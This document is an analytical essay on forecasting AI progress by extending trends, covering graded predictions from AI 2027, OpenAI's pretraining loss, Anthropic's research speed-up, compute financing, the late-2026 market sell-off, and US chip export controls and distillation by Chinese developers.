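*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, so a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality. An update based on data up to July raised the figure to 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent.

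The 65 and 80 percent figures are averages since the scenario began. If the average rose that much in less than eight months, progress in those months must have been close to the scenario's pace, unless the new data also raised the grade for 2025. *AI 2027* may therefore have erred mostly by predicting the speedup too early.

The average also hides large differences between predictions. The scenario expected models to score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

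The scenario's time-horizon curve shows how hard it is to judge a steepening forecast early. The published graph showed models reaching 4 hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that August, a reader of tdo's thread called the result strong evidence against the curve. Models passed 3 hours the following April, so the curve was off by months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found an error in the published graph. Actual time horizons were slightly ahead of the trajectory they had meant to show.

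*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) describes a much larger error. OpenAI and Google have both published data on the length of tasks their models can complete in the companies' own work. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as those Google measured. Some gap is expected, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and checkable answers, and ordinary work often has neither. A constant gap would change the level of the trend but not its slope. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a slower trend, but they are a good reason not to use benchmark horizons to predict when AI will automate research.

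### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest break from a trend is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. Cotra and Denain based that comparison on 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, that OpenAI had measured on the same sample of its own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as evidence that pretraining was not reaching its limits, though many people had suspected it was.

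One possible explanation is that OpenAI's researchers now use AI to find better training methods. If so, loss could keep falling quickly, or fall even faster, as the AI improves.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation and calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. During that time its staff kept finding improvements that they couldn't fully use, and the company's supply of chips kept growing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the stored-up improvements and then trained a few progressively larger models. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left enough time,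 since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

If gw is right, the steep fall will end once OpenAI has caught up, and a forecaster should extend neither slope. Assuming the later slope held until November, loss has fallen by an average of about 0.047 a year since late 2022. That is roughly twice the old rate of 0.022 and less than a third of the new rate of 0.156.

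The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The later slope covers less than a year, and OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used. With those figures, outsiders could estimate how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, but they still would not know whether people or AI had found the methods.

Part of the break could also be measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, and it may not have corrected the loss figures for that. But GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the change could distort the earlier slope without creating a break in February 2026.

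Other measures show no matching break. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, almost the same as the 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Individual scores are uncertain by about three points either way, but a sevenfold acceleration would still have been obvious.

METR suggested a reason for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability scores in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarised. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more text while they work on a problem. This skill affects scores on the Epoch index and on MCI, a similar index that METR uses, but pretraining loss doesn't measure it. A new model that gains less from extra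 writing than earlier models did could therefore be much better at predicting text and still score only a little higher. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note went through less review than its usual reports.

A forecast that assumed capability follows loss would have predicted too little progress before 2026, as Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows, and too much since.

### Anthropic's faster progress

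METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a smaller speed-up at Anthropic. After working at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

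Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but also thought other factors had influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

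If the guess of 80 percent is about right, Anthropic's progress is an example of a reinforcing response. As models get better at research, the company gives them more of it to do, and the next models arrive sooner. Some well-informed people had expected a weaker effect. For example, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

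Anthropic's recent speed-up could also be a delayed catch-up with OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The pace of Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of training models to reason a year later than OpenAI did.

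The shape of the speed-up is also uncertain. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A forecaster who mistakes part of the jump for a steeper slope will project too much growth in every later year.

### More capability without a larger training run

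Most of these errors concern how fast a measure rose, but training compute may be an example of a direction error. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. If the compute used to train leading models had kept growing fivefold a year, GPT-5 would have used about twice as much as GPT-4.5. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. Their best guess was that no single run had been larger at all.

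If that guess is correct, the static forecast was at least badly wrong about the size of the change. It was also wrong about the direction if GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo stress that they are very uncertain, because companies now publish little about training compute. They found that the companies' total compute was mostly growing as *AI 2027* had predicted, so any break from the trend would be in the compute used for individual training runs.

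Capability rose even though training compute stayed flat. GPT-4.5 scored about 138 on the Epoch index, and GPT-5 scored 150 just over five months later. Models without reasoning were improving by 6 points a year, so at their pace the gain of about 12 points would have taken two years. Someone who had correctly predicted flat training compute and assumed that capability depended on it would have forecast no gain.

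The likely reason is that developers changed their methods. Mowshowitz concludes from the loss data that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after the pretraining stage. OpenAI had trouble improving its models through pretraining and found that other methods worked better. Because it switched, the trend in results continued even though the trend in one input had stalled.

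### Do long trends already contain responses?

That episode also supports the best defence of trend lines. Since 2019, developers have repeatedly run into obstacles, changed their methods and raised more money, and METR's trend in time horizons already includes the results, just as Moore's law included the chip industry's efforts to keep up with it. A forecaster who lowers the trend because of a new obstacle may be forgetting that developers overcame similar ones before. Anyone who cut their forecast of AI capability in 2025 after learning that pretraining had stalled would have done worse than someone who ignored the news.

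In this case, the longer trend predicted worse than the shorter one. If this defence were fully right, it should have predicted better, because longer trends include more responses. The seven-month doubling time, based on six years of data, was less accurate than a faster rate initially based on six data points. The Epoch index gives a similar result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led it in June 2024 with a score of 130. At 6 points a year, the leading score would have been about 142 by June 2026, but it reached 162.

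The older data reflected how developers worked before reasoning models. Epoch AI compared different curves and found that two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such conditions. A trend reflects the kinds of responses people have already made, in the areas where they made them.

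A forecaster who extends a trend must therefore choose how much of the past to use, and the data don't show when an old slope has stopped applying. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events with no known cause, quantifies this uncertainty. If a trend has held for n years, the chance that it holds for one more is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a trend that has lasted six years, that is 7/8. The chance that it lasts two more years is 7/8 × 8/9, or about 78 percent. The remaining 22 percent is the same whether the possible cause of a break is a shortage of chips or a breakthrough in training, and it covers breaks in both directions, including upward ones like the break in METR's seven-month trend.

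To do better, a forecaster needs to know what causes the trend. OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat for three years and showed no sign of what would happen in February 2026. Someone who knew that the company had unused chips and a backlog of untested improvements would have had good reason to expect a rebound. But such explanations are much easier to find afterwards, and forecasters who reasoned about causes in advance have a mixed record. *AI 2027* included a detailed account of AI speeding up research and predicted too fast a pace. Greenblatt considered the same mechanism and probably predicted too slow a pace. Todd correctly predicted in March 2025 that four drivers of progress would all keep working, but still underestimated how much they would improve AI by the end of 2026.

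Trend lines have also had an easy test so far, because none of these capability measures has fallen for a sustained period and any upward line would have got the direction right. In the invented example of investors who respond a year late, the static line was also exactly right for two years before spending stopped growing and then fell. The record since 2019 is good evidence that developers can work around technical obstacles, but it includes no case in which developers, their investors or a government tried to stop the growth.

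## How do investors respond, and what does that do to compute growth?

Developers can keep multiplying their training compute only as long as someone will pay for it. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. It credited the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The hardware for the largest runs then cost a few million dollars. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon.

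In *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what continuing the trend would cost at the cloud prices of the time.

| Date on the trend line | Cost of the largest training run |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
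| May 2023 | $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion, the same share of the US economy as a year of the Apollo programme |
| June 2026 | More than the US economy produces in a year |

Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the last of these dates would only move to May 2027. When compute use doubles every 3.4 months, a budget ten times as large lasts only eleven months longer. Lohn and Musser, who counted chips instead of dollars, similarly found that by the end of 2025 a single run would have needed every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years.

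They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and that growth would probably slow rather than stop. Growth did slow. Epoch AI has measured fivefold annual growth since 2020, which multiplies compute by about 3,000 over five years. The rate OpenAI reported in 2018 would have multiplied it by about 200,000, so a forecaster who extended that rate would have overestimated the increase more than sixtyfold. Reluctance to pay may not explain all of the difference. Epoch AI found in 2022 that compute had doubled about every six months since deep learning began, so OpenAI's rate may have been too high even for the years it covered.

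A cost calculation like this gives the latest date by which a trend must break, but it can't show when people will start to limit their spending or how fast compute will grow afterwards. Lohn and Musser thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson. They advised the US government to invest in researchers instead of simply trying to outspend rivals on compute. Investors then paid for several more years of very fast growth.

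### From one model to the next

AI investment and model capability form a feedback loop. A more capable model earns more revenue, so investors expect higher returns, lend more and pay more for shares. Developers and cloud companies spend the money on chips and data centres, and the extra compute helps train a better model. Each step can reinforce the trend, but each also has its own limits and delays.

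| Step | Approximate time | What can restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| A better model earns revenue | Weeks to months | Weak demand, or too little compute to serve customers |
| Expected revenue attracts loans and share purchases | Months | Higher interest rates, doubts about returns |
| Suppliers deliver a large chip order | Just over a year, in stages | Chip production |
| Builders complete a gigawatt data centre | Two years | Power, permits, construction delays |
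| Operators install the chips | Weeks to three months | Technical faults |
| Developers train a large model | Three to four months | Failed runs |

An AI developer's revenue can grow very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while demand for AI that writes software was surging.

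Developers have to order compute long before they know how much they will need. Anthropic's finance chief has warned that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes one or two years later (24/7 Wall St., 2026). For example, revenue that grows 10 percent a month rises almost tenfold in two years, but at 12 percent a month it rises fifteenfold. A company that orders compute for 12 percent growth but grows at 10 percent has bought about 50 percent more than it needs, and a mistake of that kind could bankrupt it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data centre investment as a bet that computing power will remain important.

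Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic financed part of that bet. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. It agreed to lease chips for five years, and a company set up for the purpose borrowed against those payments to buy them. Lenders led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion, enough to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that had no guarantee and would be repaid last. Developers at five sites borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres, and Google guaranteed part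 of the rent.

The lenders were relying on revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned. Much of it soon arrived, and annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, which should make the next loan easier to get. Supplier guarantees reinforce growth in the same way, but they could also make a reversal worse. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom could lose chip sales just as it had to pay up to $29 billion on its guarantee.

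Construction is the slowest step. A one-gigawatt data centre uses roughly as much power as a million US homes, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its upfront cost at $38 billion. Once financing, installation and training are included, almost three years can pass between a rise in expected returns and the first model trained at a new site. Some of the compute that came into use in late 2026 therefore reflects what investors expected in 2024. In the invented example, investors responded only a year late, and that was enough to make spending overshoot and then fall.

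The last step, from compute to capability, has strongly diminishing returns. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, estimate that halving a model's error rate through training compute alone requires about 90 times as much compute. Reaching that level would take just under three years if compute grew fivefold a year, and about five years if it grew 2.5-fold.

### How fast is compute growing now?

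The answer depends on which compute a forecaster means. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and the group's other trackers give these rates:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | about 3.3× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |
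| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Capital spending of five large cloud companies | 1.7× |

The last two rows fit together, because 1.7-fold growth in spending times the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar is about 2.5.

Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, about sixfold, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next-generation Rubin chips by July 2026. The total computing power of Google chips shipped through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

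Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world total grows only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, chip production would limit their growth.

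To keep growing fourfold a year from that point, they would need total capital spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving by 49 percent annually. If they reached that point in 2027, with total AI spending at $1 trillion, spending would have to reach about $19 trillion by 2030, more than half of what the US economy now produces in a year. Lohn and Musser's argument therefore applies to the present trend too, though the limit would come later. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

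### Revenue, cash and borrowing

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, at $777 billion for 2026, almost eight times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because chips and buildings last for years and much of the compute serves other customers or the cloud companies' own products, such as Instagram's systems for selecting posts and adverts.

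Developers' own compute bills are a fairer comparison. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's spending comes to close to $40 billion a year, while its annualised revenue was around $65 billion. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, and its annualised revenue had only just passed $25 billion in February. On these figures, Anthropic could pay its current compute bill from revenue, though it has other costs and has committed to much larger bills later. OpenAI began the year relying much more on future growth.

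Investors also compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. Anthropic's compute spending has since grown faster than OpenAI's, despite its reputation for restraint.

The hyperscalers have more cash than the developers, but they are using it up. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that cash from operations at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing 23 percent a year, while their capital spending was growing 70 percent. At those rates, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already did, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. Epoch AI called this a simple extrapolation of existing trends and noted that it did not model how AI investment might raise the companies' future cash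 flow.

The companies raised outside money before the lines crossed. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that by June they had raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. All five were still profitable, so running out of spare cash did not force them to stop building. But it did give outsiders more influence, because a company that spends more cash than it brings in has to persuade lenders or new shareholders every year, not just its own managers.

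### The sell-off of late 2026

Investors became much less willing to invest in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). That left the index almost 12 percent below its October record. An index of chip companies lost 12 percent and the chip maker AMD lost 17 percent, while Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2.2 percent each.

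The neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and often borrow to buy them, were in the most trouble. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value in a month. The annual price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record of about 12.7 percent of the insured amount.

Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) gave several reasons for the fall in tech stocks. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction, which already faced local opposition. US interest rates had risen in late summer, which made it harder for neoclouds to raise money. Investors also worried that AI might not earn enough to justify the amount being spent on it. That worry is a response to the trend, since it concerns the size of the spending. Higher interest rates would have hurt heavy borrowers regardless of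 AI.

In early December, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its estimate of neoclouds' capital spending up to 2030 by about 40 percent, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion (何, 2026, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*). It also cut its forecasts for data centre spending by 11 percent for Microsoft and 2 percent for Amazon. Its analysts blamed expensive credit and problems with construction and permits, and said that nearly all the conditions that had favoured expansion until mid-2026 had since weakened.

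These are cuts to forecasts, and none of these reports names a company that has cut its chip orders or capital plans. Microsoft came closest by tightening its oversight of some data centre projects run by Nebius and two other companies. Demand also seemed strong. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reported that companies renting out chips said customers were lined up for years. *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (中财网, 2026) reports that CoreWeave announced a further $3 billion investment from the trading firm Jane Street on the day neocloud shares fell again after the forecast cut.

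If demand holds up, higher chip rents could partly offset investors' caution. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the amount of text AI systems can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for it is growing about tenfold. By May 2026, chip rental prices had already risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. If neoclouds build less, rents should rise further, and companies that can still borrow will have more reason to build.

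In August, before the sell-off, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute. The events of November don't refute this, because Anthropic's lenders have already committed their money and are releasing it as the chips arrive, with about $24 billion due by summer 2027. But shares in Cipher, which is developing one of the five sites, fell more than 14 percent on 5 November, so the next project of this kind will probably be more expensive to finance.

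### Slower growth and shrinkage

Even after the cuts, analysts expect capital spending to rise. Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts that spending by hyperscalers and neoclouds will grow about 40 percent in 2027 and by a high single-digit percentage in 2028. Vanguard's figures for hyperscalers, based on analysts' consensus, show a similar plateau. The table converts those figures into computing power, assuming that each dollar will keep buying 1.49 times as much as it did the year before.

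| Year | Hyperscalers' capital spending | Computing power it would buy (2026 = 1) | At 2.5× growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 4.7 | 15.6 |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 7.6 | 39.1 |

The static line would be about five times too high by 2030, but it would still correctly predict growth. The companies would buy more computing power in 2029 than in 2028, even though spending dips. If performance per dollar kept improving at this rate, annual spending would have to fall by about a third before companies bought less computing power than the year before. Because performance per dollar improves in jumps, a smaller fall in spending could reduce purchases in a year without a new chip generation.

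Analysts could easily be wrong about the plateau. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Adding 70 percent to Vanguard's 2025 figure of $416 billion would have given a forecast of $707 billion. The January consensus may not have covered exactly the same companies, but the trend line was probably much closer. However, 2026 was an easy year to extrapolate, because investors were supplying record amounts of money.

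Total spending can also be a poor guide to AI compute. The hyperscalers' capital spending fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, even though the computing power of AI chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023. The most likely explanation is that buyers moved money from other equipment to AI chips. They have less room to do that again now that AI takes up so much of their spending.

A fall in chip purchases takes even longer to reduce the compute in use. Suppose companies buy chips with 1, 2.5 and 6.25 units of computing power in three successive years. If chips last three years, the companies then have 9.75 units. If they halve their purchases to 3.125 units a year, they will have 11.9 units after the first year and 12.5 after the second. The total falls only in the third year, to 9.4. A forecaster who watched only the total would see two more years of growth after purchases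 had halved.

If the sell-off reduces compute, the effect should therefore appear mainly from 2028, when sites that companies would have started in late 2026 were due to open. UBS analysts estimated in November that about 30 percent of the US data centre capacity expected that year could be at risk from pauses in construction, which depend at least as much on governments as on lenders.

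## How do governments respond, and in which direction?

Governments can push an AI trend either way. An export ban or a refused building permit can slow it, and a tax break or a faster permit can speed it up. Some policies only redirect growth. If Nvidia can't sell a chip to a Chinese company while other customers are waiting, one of them will probably buy it, and total chip sales will hardly change. Forecasters therefore have to work out whether a policy will raise or lower the specific quantity they are forecasting, and the effect may not be the one the government intended.

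| Policy | Usual trigger | Delay | Direct effect | Likely counter-reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Fear of a rival, evidence of smuggling | Weeks to years | The rival gets fewer chips | Domestic chips, rented compute, smuggling, efficiency, distillation |
| Rules on developers | Accidents, public worry | Often a year or more | More testing and reporting | Hurried releases, longer internal use |
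| Limits on data centres | Power bills, local opposition | About two years until compute is affected | Fewer or later sites | Building elsewhere |
| Support for building | Fear of falling behind | About two years | More or earlier sites | Local opposition, matching support from rivals |
| Talks between governments | Summits, incidents | Months to years | Often none at first | New restrictions as bargaining chips |

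### American limits on chip exports to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also restricts sales of the lithography machines that print the densest chips. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that American lawmakers regard chips as a key advantage over China, and that concern has grown about AI's use in hacking and bioweapon design.

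Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, as the US government intended. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 percent to China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. But export controls can't explain the whole difference. According to The Next Web (2026), private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the US in one year, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China. Those figures leave out state funding, and some of the gap may result from the controls, since investors have less reason to back a developer that can't buy chips. Still, American companies would probably have bought far more chips than Chinese ones without the controls.

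Making chips domestically has been China's slowest response. Huawei's best AI chip of 2026 has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia about 6 million, leaving Huawei with roughly 25 times less total computing power. Huawei is compensating by making larger chips, designing them for less precise arithmetic, and planning systems that link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. It can also draw on China's plentiful electricity. Yet its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, has only about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

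Nvidia has long argued for selling chips to China. The usual reasoning is that export controls hand Chinese customers to Huawei, whose growing revenue then pays for better chips. If that effect were large enough, the controls would eventually increase Chinese compute, and a forecaster who expected a decrease would have been wrong about the direction. But more revenue won't get Huawei the best lithography machines, because the US keeps them from China and Chinese companies probably won't make them until after 2030. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until then, so the controls should keep reducing Chinese compute for the rest of this decade.

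Renting chips abroad is much quicker. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to China in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s. Huawei's output for the year is about 750,000 on the figures above, so renting may have added more compute than the domestic industry did.

Smuggling adds an unknown amount to China's chip supply. US agencies began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into chips diverted to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

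Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. DeepSeek's R1 model rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Developers everywhere want cheaper models, so DeepSeek might have found the same savings with unlimited chips, but scarcity gave it a stronger reason to look.

### Distillation

The most disputed reaction is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen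 on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of compute because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times. Limits on chip exports don't stop distillation, because the chips that produce the answers can stay outside China.

Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers still need compute to train the new model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too.

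In the autumn of 2026, American developers strengthened their defences against distillation, and for about two months Chinese companies released no major flagship model. In late October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) calls the release a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, and notes that Moonshot had credited its previous model to original architecture. But the release is weak evidence against that claim. Developers that distil can keep using answers they collected before the defences went up, so an effect might take longer than two months to appear.

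If distillation matters a lot, the Chinese trend depends partly on the American one. Better American models give Chinese developers better answers to train on, so a slowdown in the US would slow Chinese progress too. A forecaster who extends the two trends separately would miss this.

### What the gap between Chinese and American models shows

Researchers often compare the United States and China by their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese, while the best American models are closed.

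In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a public closed model first reached it. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, so two people who measure it a month apart can reach quite different conclusions from the same models.

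The gap also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a cybersecurity score of 160, the highest of any open-weight model. That placed it between OpenAI models released in March and April, or six to seven months behind, although some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

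| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Chinese and US models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |

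These gaps are smaller than one would expect from the difference in compute. If capability depended only on training compute, which grows about fivefold a year, a developer with a ninth as much would reach the same level about 16 months later. Most of the measured gaps are less than half that. Efficiency and distillation could account for the difference, but so could how each country uses its chips. American companies divide theirs among several competing developers and millions of customers, so the largest Chinese training runs may use more than a ninth as much compute as the largest American ones.

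It is unclear whether the controls have failed, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. Chinese developers might have drawn level, or they might be only a few weeks closer.

A gap measured in months leaves out several other things. As Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A four-month gap also represents a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. It equals about 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the pace of models without reasoning, but almost 5 at the pace of reasoning models. Two countries with equally good models can also differ greatly in how many copies they can run. Parrack argues that this matters more as AI improves, because spare compute can then run more AI researchers and more AI workers throughout the economy.

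Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the gap could grow to nine months as export controls and the crackdown on distillation take effect.

### Hurrying before a rule takes effect

American chip policy has changed direction more than once. The Biden administration introduced a rule requiring licences for chip exports to much of the world. In early 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not issue a replacement until 16 November 2026. In the meantime, chips worth billions of dollars went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), another Reuters report.

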